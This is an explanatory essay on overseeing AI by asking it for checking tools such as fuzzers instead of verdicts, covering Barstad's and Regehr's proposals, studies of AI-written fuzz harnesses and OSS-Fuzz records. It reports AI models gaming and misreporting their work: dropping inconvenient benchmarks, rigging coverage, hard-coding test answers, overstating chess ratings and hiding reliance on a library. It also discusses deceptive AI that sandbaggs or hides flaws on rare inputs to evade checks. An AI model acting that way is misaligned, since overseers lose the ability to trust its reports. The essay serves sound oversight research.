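# Asking AI to build checking tools instead of giving verdicts, as a way to oversee it

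## What it means to ask an AI for a checking tool instead of a verdict

People now ask AI systems many questions whose answers they cannot check. Instead of asking for a *verdict*, which is the AI's direct answer to a question, a person can ask for a *checking tool*, which is a program that helps them answer it themselves. People can inspect the tool, run it and reuse it to settle many questions of the same kind. It might be a test suite, a proof that a computer can verify, or a fuzzer, which feeds large numbers of generated inputs to other software to find faults. AI safety researchers discuss this strategy because they worry that an AI might deceive the people overseeing it, while software engineers who discuss it worry mostly about bad code.

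### One image parser, three possible answers

Suppose a developer wants to add an image parser to a messaging app. The parser turns the bytes of an image file into pixels. Strangers will send files to the app, and a malformed file can make a faulty parser write outside the memory set aside for it, which sometimes lets the sender take over the phone. The developer did not write the parser and has no time to read all of it, so they ask an AI whether the parser is safe to use.

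The AI could reply that the code is safe. To accept this verdict, the developer has to believe that the AI examined the relevant code, understood it, meant the same thing by "safe", and reported what it found. The developer can test very little of this. Asking again or asking a different AI could provide some evidence if the answers agree, but two models trained on similar data may well miss the same fault. An explanation comes from the same AI as the verdict, and it helps only as far as the developer can follow it.

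Or the AI could reply that the parser is unsafe and attach a small file, with a command that makes the parser crash on it. This is a *reproducer*, an input with instructions that make a reported fault happen again on anyone's machine. If the developer runs the command and the parser crashes, they hardly need to trust the AI. They still need to find out whether the crash also happens in the version the app will use, and whether an attacker could exploit it. But no single file can show that a parser has no faults, so an AI that searched hard and found nothing has no more to attach than one that never looked.

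Finally, the AI could write a fuzzer, a program that runs the parser on many generated files. The developer leaves it running overnight, and any crash it finds comes with the file that caused it. If it finds no crashes, that is evidence about the parser only if the generated files get past the parser's opening checks and the fuzzer detects when something goes wrong. These are assumptions about a program, so the developer can test them by putting an old, known bug back into the parser to see whether the fuzzer finds it, or by measuring *coverage*, the share of the parser's code that the generated files executed. A colleague who distrusts the AI can repeat all of this, and the same fuzzer will run on the parser's next release. There is still a *residual risk*, the chance that faults remain after testing has found none.

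### Why people may be unable to judge the work

Oversight of an AI system means evaluating what it does and correcting it where necessary. Researchers call the difficult version *scalable oversight*, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) asked how to make good use of limited human attention when training a model. Bowman and colleagues (2022) asked how people can supervise a system that may be better than they are at most of the skills a task needs. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that oversight has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review.

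An AI's work can be hard to check even when people are able to understand it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a model that must work out which laws a company has broken from hundreds of pages of records. A lawyer could check the answer only by reading the records, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of work will overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

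Some experiments have also tested how well people judge answers when they have only one adviser's verdict. Researchers call this arrangement *consultancy* and usually compare it with debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges were less accurate under consultancy when the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. With human advisers, many mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A reproducer or a fuzzer gives some protection against this because the evidence comes from running the software.

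To deal with the flood of AI-written code, Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to question the people responsible for a piece of work, who would have to explain it without AI help. They regard approval without comprehension as meaningless. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) puts more of the burden on the AI. It observes that users check coding agents' work by hand, which is tedious, and proposes that agents supply whatever makes checking manageable, such as a written summary of how a data pipeline treats missing values. But such a summary is still the AI's account of its own work, so it is closer to a verdict than to a tool. Asking for a checking tool is a bet on an approach between these two. A person still has to understand something, but it can be the tool, which may be far smaller than the thing it checks.

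### Barstad's proposal: ask for the program, not the move

Tor Økland Barstad developed the AI safety version of this idea in a series of posts in 2022. The first, *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, supposes that developers have a superintelligent system confined to a computer and no grounds for trusting it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities at or above the human level.) The confined system would be very good at predicting which answers look right to people, so if developers asked it for the source code of a safe AI, it would produce something convincing whether or not the code was safe. Barstad therefore looks for requests where an answer can't easily look right without being right, such as asking for a proof of a mathematical conjecture. More generally, he suggests asking for a "solution-generator", a function that produces answers throughout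 some domain, instead of the one answer a person wants.

He later named these programs Specialized Transparent Verifiable Programs, or STVs. Specialized means the program handles a narrow range of tasks. Transparent means people can understand how it works with no more effort than the task requires. Verifiable means they can establish how it behaves by proof, by testing its parts, or by comparing its output with real data. Barstad treats all three properties as matters of degree.

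Barstad uses chess as an example. A person who wants good moves could ask the AI for a move and a justification, but Barstad would ask it for a program that searches for good moves. If the AI had a reason to mislead the person about one position, it could supply a bad move with a plausible story, whereas a program would have to play every other position too, and the AI may not know which position the person cares about. People can also play the program against other chess programs and count the wins, and they may find a narrow program easier to follow than the reasons behind a single move. It may even be possible to formally prove some of the program's properties, and Barstad would treat a failure to prove things about a very narrow program as a warning sign.

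The argument about readability is weaker than the rest. Barstad grants that it assumes the AI will choose to write clear code. He answers that people would notice if a superintelligence wrote muddled code. That answer works only if they know how capable the system is, and in the discussion under his first post he accepts that a system might pretend to be less capable than it is.

A deceptive AI could build a program that passes every test and still misbehaves on some rare input. Barstad raises this objection himself, and calls it an open question whether anyone can rule out such hidden behaviour. He suggests ways to make hiding it harder. One is to push for general programs, because unexplained special cases would look suspicious, just as a calculator with separate circuitry for 237 + 418 would. Another is to have several systems write the same program independently and compare the outputs.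 A person could also ask one copy of the AI for the answer and another copy for the generator, with neither copy aware of the other request, and see whether the results agree.

John Maxwell, replying to the first post, doubted that machine-checkable proofs would help much. He said that finding the right specification (the precise statement of what a program is supposed to achieve) is among the hardest parts of formal verification and seems a bad thing to delegate to an unfriendly AI. He also pointed out that the AI can look for flaws in a program that checks its output. He thought the result would be a probabilistic safety measure, worth having if people stack enough of them together, which seems a fair description of what Barstad's safeguards could achieve. Barstad says that much of the material is older than his posts. He quotes Nick Bostrom's suggestion of asking a superintelligence for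 proofs, which are hard to find and easy to check, and Paul Christiano's view that in most fields verifying work is much easier than producing it.

### Regehr's version: leave the AI no room to do the job badly

John Regehr, a computer scientist who builds software tools and teaches testing, reached a similar conclusion from everyday experience with coding agents. In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, Regehr (2026) argues that nobody can count on a language model to do part of a job well if it has the option of doing that part poorly. His remedy is to "take away the freedom to do the job badly" by giving the model programs that check its output automatically. In testing, an *oracle* is whatever decides whether a result is right or wrong. A single test case is a weak oracle, while a fuzzer is a stronger one because it stands in for an enormous collection of test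 cases. Regehr thinks fuzzers would have caught bugs that an AI-written C compiler still had after passing large test suites.

Regehr's most detailed example comes from compilers. To optimise a program, a compiler needs small functions that work out facts about values in advance, such as that a number's last bit is always zero. Such a function is sound if every fact it returns is true, and precise if it returns as much true information as possible. Either goal is easy to meet alone, because a function that returns nothing is sound, and precision is easy for a function that is allowed to be wrong. Regehr gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex one tool that verified soundness and another that measured precision. Together, the tools constrained Codex so tightly that it produced better functions than any he had seen in a real compiler or in his own group's earlier work. He had set no limit on code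 size, and some of the functions were rather large.

Regehr thinks models still need watching even when oracles check their work. He has seen models leave out inconvenient benchmarks, rig coverage measurements, and hard-code the expected answers to particular tests. He also knows of no good oracle for some qualities, such as sound architecture and much of security. A fuzzer, for example, may never detect that a program misuses a cryptographic library.

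Barstad and Regehr both use programs in place of trust, but they differ over who writes the programs. Regehr's oracles are mostly existing tools, such as fuzzers, type checkers and formal verifiers. People built them for other purposes, so their track record doesn't depend on the AI whose work they check. In Barstad's scheme, the AI writes the program people will rely on, so someone has to check that program first. Whether the developer with the image parser is closer to Barstad's case or Regehr's depends on how much of the fuzzer the AI wrote and how much rests on older components.

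### Three claims to test

Asking for a checking tool is better than asking for verdicts only if three things are true. Auditing one tool must take less work than auditing the many verdicts it replaces. People other than the AI must be able to repeat the tool's results and test them independently. And a general tool must offer less opportunity for an error aimed at one case. Since 2025 several groups have done more or less what Barstad imagined, in chess and other games, and their results already complicate all three claims.

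Reusing a program does save money. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoHarness* that 78% of the losses of Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash in a chess competition came from illegal moves. They had the same model write a program that decides whether a move is legal, using the game's error messages to correct each draft. In test play across 145 games, including chess, the finished programs let no illegal move through. For 16 single-player games, the researchers had the model write the whole player as code. Running those players cost almost nothing, while running two versions of GPT-5.2 on the same games cost about $640. These figures cover only computation. The claim about auditing concerns human time, and a program that is cheap to run can still take a person a long time to read.

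In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a game's rules as a program, which a standard search algorithm then consulted to choose moves. This matched or beat the same model choosing moves directly in nine out of ten games. The researchers list verifiability among the advantages, but say that everything depends on the program being correct. Independent testing worked well for finding errors. After 500 calls to the model, the gin rummy program was still failing many tests drawn from recorded games.

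Re-running an AI's own test is much weaker evidence than running an independent one. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) found this with 34 chess programs written by AI agents. Fifteen came with a script, also written by the agent, that estimated the program's strength in Elo points, the usual chess rating, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Eleven of the fifteen overstated it by between 200 and 1,100 points. When Acher and Jézéquel re-ran the rating procedures of eleven programs, nine came within 150 points of the original claim, yet the repeated figures were on average 348 points too high. The procedures used too few games, played too fast, and re-running them repeated the error. Only matches against outside opponents of known strength exposed it. Reading the code also helped, because one agent,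 asked for a chess program in CSS, a language for styling web pages, produced early drafts that left the chess to an existing Python library without saying so.

The weakest hope is that a tool's generality will keep out targeted errors. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) describes a test in which a model wrote rule programs for a small chess-like game. The description it worked from left out the rule that the player with more pieces wins if the game reaches its move limit. This rule decides about 2.5% of games between random players and about half of games between competent ones. To pass, each program had to agree perfectly with the real game on a sample of random games. If a rule comes into play in a share *r* of random games, the chance that *N* of them all miss it is (1 − *r*)^*N*. At 2.5%, that is about 36% for 40 games and under 1% for 200. Nine of the 20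 programs passed, and all nine then underperformed in actual play, winning 34.5% of the time where an even match would give about 50%.

Nobody in this experiment was trying to deceive anyone. The programs were general and right about nearly everything, but the flaw was where random testing rarely reaches, which is also where an AI with something to hide would want to put it. Aguilar Martín built another game by hand to have such a blind spot, and replacing one of 2,000 random test games with a game from a trusted, competent player was enough to expose the error. A fuzzer for the image parser can have the same gap. If it never generates a file that uses some rare compression mode, it can run for weeks without a crash even though the code for that mode has a fault.

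## How a fuzzer works and which parts an AI can write

Several pieces of software determine whether a fuzzer ever tries that rare compression mode, and an AI usually writes only some of them. Most modern fuzzers are *coverage-guided*, which means they make random changes to existing inputs, run the program on the results, and keep any input that makes it execute new code. The engine does this automatically, but somebody has to connect it to the software being tested. *Orion* (2025), a paper on automating that work, lists jobs that analysts still did by hand, including choosing what to test, writing the connecting code and preparing example inputs.

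### A harness for a toy parser

A toy version of the image parser shows how a fuzzer's parts work together. Each file it reads has five bytes: the letters I and M, a width, a height and a colour. The parser sets aside memory for the picture and fills it with that colour.

```c
uint8_t *parse_image(const uint8_t *file, size_t size) {
    if (size < 5) return NULL;
    if (file[0] != 'I') return NULL;
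    if (file[1] != 'M') return NULL;
    uint8_t width = file[2], height = file[3], colour = file[4];
    uint8_t count = width * height;      // the fault
    uint8_t *pixels = malloc(count);
    for (int i = 0; i < width * height; i++)
        pixels[i] = colour;
    return pixels;
}
```

A variable of type `uint8_t` holds numbers from 0 to 255, and larger numbers wrap around, so 256 becomes 0 and 257 becomes 1. If a picture has more than 255 pixels, the parser sets aside too little memory, but the loop still writes every pixel.

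A fuzzing engine produces raw bytes and has no idea what to do with them. A *harness* is the short program that turns those bytes into calls to the code under test:

```c
#include <stddef.h>
#include <stdint.h>
#include <stdlib.h>

uint8_t *parse_image(const uint8_t *file, size_t size);

int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    uint8_t *pixels = parse_image(data, size);
    free(pixels);    // release the memory before the next input
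    return 0;
}
```

LibFuzzer, a widely used engine, looks for the function with this odd name and calls it repeatedly with different bytes. In *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) say a harness must convert bytes into arguments of the right types, call library functions in a meaningful order, handle errors without crashing, and release memory. The toy harness has little to do because the parser accepts raw bytes, but a harness for an image encoder would first have to build a whole picture out of them. The security company Trail of Bits also wants harnesses to be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same behaviour. Otherwise, nobody can reliably reproduce a crash.

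One command builds the fuzzer:

```
clang -g -fsanitize=fuzzer,address harness.c parser.c -o fuzz_image
```

Here `fuzzer` adds libFuzzer, and `address` adds AddressSanitizer. A *sanitizer* is a set of checks that the compiler inserts into a program to stop it when a fault occurs, such as an invalid memory access.

### One input on its way to a crash

Suppose the only starting input is `aaaaa`. The parser finds no I at the start and returns. The engine makes altered copies by replacing, inserting, deleting or repeating bytes, and nearly all of them fail the same check. Eventually one copy is `Iaaaa`, which reaches the line that checks for an M. The compiler has added a marker to each stretch of code, so the engine detects that this input reached new code and saves it for further changes.

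Later, a change to `Iaaaa` produces `IMaaa`, which passes both checks. The letter a has the byte value 97, so the parser reads a picture 97 pixels wide and 97 high. The picture has 9,409 pixels, but `count` wraps round to 193, so the loop's 194th write lands outside the memory set aside for it. An ordinary build might well finish without showing any error. AddressSanitizer surrounds each block of memory with a forbidden zone and checks every read and write, so it stops the program at that write and prints the type of fault and the chain of calls that led to it.

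Coverage feedback makes this search much shorter. A generator that picked all five bytes at random would get both letters right about once in 65,536 tries (256 × 256). An engine that changes one random byte to a random value has a 1 in 1,280 chance (5 × 256) of getting the next letter right, so it needs about 2,560 tries to get both if it always works on its newest saved input. For a four-letter signature in a seven-byte file, random generation would need about 4.3 billion tries, and the engine with feedback would need about 7,200.

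That saving disappears if the parser compares all four letters at once, because three correct letters then reach no new code. *Binary Coverage the Wrong Way* (Charlie, 2026) describes older fuzzers running for a week without getting past a check like this. A person can help by supplying a valid file to start from, or a *dictionary*, which is a list of strings, such as format signatures, for the engine to insert. More computing power is often a poor substitute. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* reports that Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java, exploited 8 of 54 vulnerabilities in 12 hours on 3 cores, and the same 8 in 24 hours on 50 cores. Half of its targets reached 95% of their final coverage within 15 minutes.

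After a crash, a minimising tool shortens the file that caused it. If that file had been `IMaaa` followed by a thousand stray bytes, the tool would delete pieces and re-run the parser, keeping each deletion if the parser still crashed, until only five bytes remained. The fuzzer will also have found many other files that trigger the same fault. Sheng and colleagues treat two crashes as duplicates if the three innermost calls in their traces match. The final report contains a reproducer, which consists of the trace, the shortened file and the command that runs the parser on it.

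If the fuzzer finds no crash, someone needs to find out how much of the parser it tested. SRLabs' *Fuzzing Made Easy #8* (2026) explains that the engine's own markers steer the search but don't show a person which functions or branches the fuzzer reached. To see that, the person rebuilds the parser with coverage measurement switched on and runs all the saved inputs through it.

### Which parts an AI writes

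The table shows the usual division of labour when people ask an AI for a fuzzer.

| Part | Who writes it | What the AI can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | AI | Which functions run, in what order and with what arguments |
| Starting inputs, dictionaries and input generators | AI, often from existing samples | Which features of a file format appear |
| Build script | AI | Which optional code the build includes |
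| Fuzzing engine | Existing projects such as libFuzzer and AFL++ | How long each harness runs |
| Compiler and sanitizer | Existing projects | Which checks are on |
| Crash sorting | Existing tools match traces, and an AI often judges causes | Which crashes reach a person |

*FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that closely follows this pattern. The agents write build scripts and harnesses, but the engine, the sanitizers and the coverage tools are ordinary software. Builds often fail. An earlier study cited in the paper counted 91,240 failures among 968,922 builds on OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects. When a build fails, the agent reads the error, revises the script and tries again. For starting inputs, FuzzAgent searches related projects for sample files, because language models struggle to produce structured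 binary formats directly.

This division is useful to an auditor because the AI chooses where to look, while older, widely tested software detects memory faults. If AddressSanitizer reports a write outside a block of memory, the auditor does not have to take the AI's word for it. The compiler, sanitizer and engine belong to the *trusted base*, the parts of a checking process that must be correct for its result to mean anything. The AI did not write them, and thousands of other projects rely on them. So the developer from the first section is in Regehr's position if the fuzzer finds a crash. If it finds none, the developer is closer to Barstad's position, because the AI may have written a harness that avoids the faulty code.

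Such gaps can be hard to spot. Lyu and colleagues give an example from the compression library zlib, where an AI-written harness called the main compression function, `deflate`, and so counted as covering it. But the harness never attached a compressed file's optional header, and because it fixed which functions ran, no input could reach the code for handling that header. Another harness that called `deflateSetHeader` first could reach it. An auditor could have found the gap by checking coverage branch by branch, but not from a list of the functions tested.

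The AI also has some influence over the parts it does not write, such as sanitizers, through their settings. *Tips for more effective fuzz testing with AFL++* (2025) warns that AddressSanitizer's default settings are not ideal for fuzzing. By default, it fills only the first 4 KiB of each new block of memory with a test pattern, and the article reports that this limit had been hiding a number of bugs. An auditor therefore needs to read the build command and settings as well as the harness.

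Crash sorting is a bigger exception, because it can rely on an AI's verdict. A crash caused by the harness rather than the library is a *false alarm*. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, runs a system in which a language model makes this judgement. *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) describes how later AI steps skip any crash that the system has classified as unreachable. If the model is wrong, a real fault may never be reported. The system keeps those crashes in its database, so a person can re-run them to check.

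Some newer systems also have the AI write part of the oracle. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes one called CODE-AUGUR, in which the model annotates the source code with conditions that should always hold while the program runs. These could catch faults that no memory check would detect, such as the toy parser painting the wrong colour. But an auditor would then have to decide whether the AI's conditions are the right ones.

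### How an AI writes a harness

Most systems have the model draft a harness, compile it, repair it and test it, going round again until the harness passes or the attempts run out. Before any of that, the system has to choose what to test. Sheng and colleagues built an AI agent called QuartetFuzz, which looks for whole features, such as reading a PNG image, and ranks them by a danger score. For a function *f* that outside data can enter through, the score is

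danger(*f*) = Σ unsafe(*g*) / *d*(*f*, *g*)

The sum runs over every function *g* that *f* can reach within 20 calls. Unsafe(*g*) counts the risky memory operations in *g*, and *d*(*f*, *g*) is the number of calls from *f* to *g*. A function with twelve risky operations three calls away therefore adds 4 to the score. The score favours large, complicated functions over simple ones that matter for security, so the agent does not follow the ranking automatically.

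Next the agent reads how the chosen function works. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested which information helps most, using 85 functions from open-source C projects. With only a function's declaration, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a working harness for 50 of them. Adding header files and the function's source code raised this to 55, while adding header files and examples of code that calls the function raised it to 64. These examples show what a declaration leaves out, such as which objects to create first and how to fill them in.

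QuartetFuzz reads two or three real callers, along with tests and header files, and writes down the rules for using each function. It cites the file and line that support each rule, so a person can check the rules without reading the whole library. When Sheng and colleagues removed this step, the number of working harnesses fell from 96 to 83 out of 100.

The first draft often fails to compile, and the model gets the error messages and tries again. A draft that compiles can still be wrong. In an example from Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024), a harness for the database SQLite tried to open data in a table that didn't exist. After a short run exposed the problem, the model added a command to create the table. A brief run can also show that a harness does nothing useful. QuartetFuzz uses a debugger to confirm that execution reaches the intended function, and tries to break its own harness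 with inputs written for that purpose. Without these probes, 12 harnesses that would otherwise have worked compiled and ran but never reached their target. A harness gets a ten-minute run and a coverage measurement only after it passes the probes.

### OSS-Fuzz-Gen, 2023 to 2024

In August 2023 Google's OSS-Fuzz team announced that it was using language models to write harnesses. At first the model only drafted harnesses and fixed compiler errors, using a simple prompt with fixed examples. Google released the framework, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, as open source in January 2024. By then it was producing harnesses that reached additional code in 160 projects, but it could not produce any working ones for many others. The team then gave the model more information about each project, including type definitions and existing tests, and had it test its harnesses and sort the crashes.

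By November 2024 the system had added coverage of more than 370,000 lines across 272 projects. It had also found 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One was in OpenSSL, the encryption library that much of the internet relies on. Google thinks that fault had probably been there for two decades, and that the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it. In cJSON, a small data-format library, an AI-written harness found a vulnerability in a function that a human-written harness already tested. Google explains that running a line once does not test it under every combination of settings and program states.

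These results are good evidence that AI-written harnesses can reach code that people had missed. They don't show that the AI's harnesses were better overall, since another person writing new harnesses for the same projects might also have found something. Google was still working on having a model write the fixes. In July 2026 it connected OSS-Fuzz to CodeMender, an AI agent that traces a crash to its cause and drafts a patch. Google engineers personally review each patch during the trial period (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*).

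### AI-written harnesses in 2026

Until recently, models did better when ordinary code controlled the steps. Yang and colleagues tested a system that left the planning to OpenAI's Codex agent, and it produced only 9 working harnesses for the 85 functions, far fewer than the systems with fixed steps. CERT Polska also found that a model needs a clear procedure to follow. But Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes a model that was given only a goal, to find a dangerous class of bug in zlib. The model decided to fuzz the library, wrote harnesses for a dozen entry points, turned existing tests into starting inputs, and built zlib in several variants to reach code that the normal build leaves out. Trail of Bits estimates that this would have taken a skilled researcher weeks. It ran the project with OpenAI and said it would publish the harnesses after zlib's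 maintainers released fixes, so outsiders could not inspect them at the time.

Fuzzing agents are also becoming available to ordinary developers. In September 2026, GitHub (2026) published a guide to a fuzzing workflow built on its Security Lab's Taskflow Agent, a framework for security work with AI.

In the most careful comparison with human work, Sheng and colleagues selected 100 human-written harnesses from 39 OSS-Fuzz projects, hid each one, and asked three AI systems, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write a replacement for the same function. They ran each harness ten times for ten minutes, starting with no example inputs, and took the median coverage.

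| Harnesses written by | Lines covered | Branches covered | Working harnesses | Cost per harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17.7% | 17.6% | 100 | – |
| QuartetFuzz | 17.7% | 17.5% | 96 | $1.65 |
| PromeFuzz | 12.5% | 13.4% | 74 | $1.98 |
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | 10.8% | 9.2% | 64 | $2.43 |

QuartetFuzz matched the human-written harnesses on average. Its line coverage was within two percentage points of the human figure in 72 cases, higher in 17 and lower in 11. Using a stronger model did not make up for leaving out the tools. With little more than a written checklist and a repair loop, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 76 working harnesses and Sonnet 4.6 produced 79.

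The test conditions may make the AI's harnesses look better than they are, though. Without example inputs, a ten-minute run may fail to get past a format's opening checks whoever wrote the harness, which would make good and mediocre harnesses look alike. Real projects give their fuzzers example files and run them for years. When the researchers re-ran 14 harnesses that had found no crashes, this time with specially generated starting inputs, they found five more bugs. The human-written harnesses are also public, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

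FuzzAgent gathered its own starting inputs, and Lyu and colleagues ran it for 24 hours on each of 20 libraries. It reached 45% more branches than the existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses, and the language model cost an average of $3.17 per library. Much of the gain came from libraries where the existing harnesses reached few branches. In protobuf, which converts structured data to bytes and back, the existing harnesses reached 477 branches and FuzzAgent reached 7,664. In OpenSSL, the human-written harnesses reached 35,983 branches and FuzzAgent reached only 18,227. Across all 20 libraries, FuzzAgent still left almost three quarters of the branches unexecuted.

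## What the OSS-Fuzz bug records show

The tests of AI-written harnesses described so far lasted minutes or hours. OSS-Fuzz has been running since 2016, and most of its bug reports eventually become public, so researchers can follow what people did with a fuzzer's findings over many years. According to *OSS-Fuzz*, Google's official description of the service, it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects by May 2025. In July 2026, Kilian and Ingram wrote only of "tens of thousands of bugs".

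### Why the published totals differ

Google has published totals since 2017, and they don't form a steady series.

| Date | What Google counted | Bugs | Vulnerabilities | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Found | 1,000 | 264 | 47 |
| January 2021 | Found | 25,000 | – | 375 |
| July 2022 | Found | 40,500 | – | 650 |
| February 2023 | Fixed | 28,000 | 8,800 | 850 |
| August 2023 | Found and fixed | 36,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
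| May 2025 | Found and fixed | 50,000 | 13,000 | 1,000 |

The bug total in Google's *Taking the next step* (2023) is 12,500 lower than the one Google gave for July 2022 because the later figure counts bugs fixed rather than bugs found.

The 50,000 bugs fixed by May 2025 probably include the 13,000 vulnerabilities, which are bugs that OSS-Fuzz classes as security problems. *OSS-Fuzz* (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017) counted vulnerabilities among the bugs in the first total. The later wording, "vulnerabilities and bugs", suggests they are separate, but then the total fixed would be over 63,000. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) found only 56,173 reports of both kinds marked as fixed.

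Some reports are not about bugs in the software. The January 2021 version of Google's *OSS-Fuzz* links its total to a search of the bug tracker. The search leaves out duplicates, problems with OSS-Fuzz's own infrastructure, and reports that developers marked "won't fix", but it includes unfixed bugs and failed builds. Failed builds are common. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) collected 44,102 reports, of which 13,155 were build failures or lacked details of a fix.

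Other differences are harder to explain. *Introducing OSS-Fuzz insights*, from deps.dev, a Google service that describes open-source packages, gives 30,600 bugs for July 2023. Google's *OSS-Fuzz* gave 36,000 a month later, and Google (2024) gave 34,000 in a report on the whole of 2023. It is safe to say the total is in the tens of thousands, but the year-to-year changes don't measure how well OSS-Fuzz is working.

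### From a crash to a fix

*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) describes how the service handles a crash. ClusterFuzz, the system that runs the fuzzers, discards duplicates, shortens the input, and then tries it on older versions of the software to find out when the fault first appeared. It then files a report that names the harness, the sanitizer and the type of fault, and includes the reproducer. ClusterFuzz regularly re-runs the reproducer and marks the bug as fixed when the failure stops. Only the project's members can see the report until it becomes public, 90 days after the discovery or 30 days after a fix, whichever comes first.

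One report concerned an integer overflow in binutils, a set of tools for working with compiled programs. ClusterFuzz traced the fault to changes made between 17 and 19 December 2019, filed the report on 10 January 2020, and confirmed a fix the next day. The developers could see the fault for themselves by running the input that triggered it. The same input tested the fix, so nobody had to take their word that it worked.

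Ding and Le Goues collected 23,907 such reports from 316 projects, up to October 2020. Half of the bugs whose origin ClusterFuzz could date were found within 5 days of entering the code. Of the bugs developers fixed, half were fixed within 5.3 days and 90% within the 90-day deadline.

Most of these bugs were not serious security holes. About 52% mainly threatened to make a program unavailable by crashing it, hanging it or using up its memory. Another 23% were signs of faulty logic, such as dividing by zero. About 14% could expose private data by reading the wrong memory. Only 438 reports, or 2%, were of writes outside a block of memory. This is the fault in the toy parser, and it can let an attacker run their own code. Developers fixed these bugs in a median of 2.8 days, faster than most.

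Very few of the bugs were added to the CVE list, the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Ding and Le Goues found 98 OSS-Fuzz reports cited in CVE entries, and 80 of these involved dangerous reads or writes of memory. Some entries may not cite the report behind them, so the real number could be higher. Even so, security scanners that rely on the list would miss most of the serious bugs that OSS-Fuzz found. Ding and Le Goues suggest that many developers don't know what a CVE entry is for, or don't want to go through the process of requesting one. The small number of CVE entries is therefore weak evidence about how many of the bugs mattered.

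The records are more useful for judging how much a reproducer helps, because some reports lacked a reliable one. Ding and Le Goues identified 3,139 such reports, 13% of the total.

| | Reliable reproducer | Unreliable reproducer |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 20,768 | 3,139 |
| Still unfixed | 12% | 86% |
| Median days to detect | 4 | 34 |
| Median days to fix, if fixed | 5.1 | 43 |

This very large difference fits the idea that people act on evidence they can re-run, but it doesn't come from a controlled experiment. Some of the unreliable reports probably describe no real fault, for example when a program ran slowly because the test machine was short of some resource. Unreliable reports also more often involve timeouts and memory exhaustion, which developers are more likely to leave unfixed even when they can reproduce them. The 13% is probably an underestimate, because ClusterFuzz usually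 ignores a crash that it can't repeat and reports it only if it happens very often.

A working reproducer doesn't guarantee a quick fix. Some bugs occur so often that they stop the fuzzer from testing more code, yet developers took a median of 12 days to fix them, compared with 4 days for other bugs of comparable types.

### Old bugs and new ones

The five-day detection time may overstate how fast fuzzing finds bugs, because it depends on when a bug is counted as introduced. Ding and Le Goues used ClusterFuzz's dates, which go back only as far as the service's own testing history. Keller and colleagues used the projects' change records instead. They took the reports that were public by March 2022, from 562 projects, and looked for the change that fixed each bug. They then used a standard tracing tool to identify the earlier change that had most likely introduced it. By this measure, the median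 bug had been in the code for 324 days when somebody fixed it, and 47% of the traced bugs were older than the project's first OSS-Fuzz report.

Developers wrote the fix a median of 2 days after a report arrived, and within a week in 74.5% of cases. Ding and Le Goues got a longer figure of 5.3 days because they counted until ClusterFuzz had confirmed the fix, which it can't do until the fix reaches the version it is testing.

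Keller and colleagues could work out a lifespan for only 8,048 bugs, less than a fifth of the reports they started with. Bugs that nobody fixed have no response time, so the two-day median excludes them. They also compare their 324 days with 438 days in an earlier study of security bugs, and conclude that fuzzing helps to shorten the life of a bug. That is plausible, but the two studies covered different projects and different kinds of bug, so the gap can't be credited to fuzzing alone.

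Old bugs also explain most of the decline in bug reports after a project joins OSS-Fuzz. Reports became less frequent over time in 532 of the 562 projects. When Keller and colleagues left out the bugs that predated fuzzing, the rate fell in only 278 of the 536 projects that still had enough data. The overall decline therefore came mostly from clearing old bugs rather than from developers learning to make fewer mistakes, and new bugs kept coming afterwards.

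The 2025 study by Shirai and colleagues shows the same pattern session by session. By default, OSS-Fuzz fuzzes each project once a day, typically for about ten minutes. The researchers examined about 1.12 million sessions from 878 projects, all with at least 365 coverage measurements. For the first session, the second and so on, they calculated the share of projects in which that session found a bug:

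*R*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ / *F*ᵢ

Here *F*ᵢ is the number of projects that had an *i*-th session, and *P*ᵢ is the number of those projects in which that session found a bug. The share, *P*ᵢ/*F*ᵢ, was 36% for the first session and 20% for the second. It first dropped below 5% at the 26th session, and the median after that was 2.19%. At one session a day, about eight sessions a year would find a bug in an average project, even after years of fuzzing.

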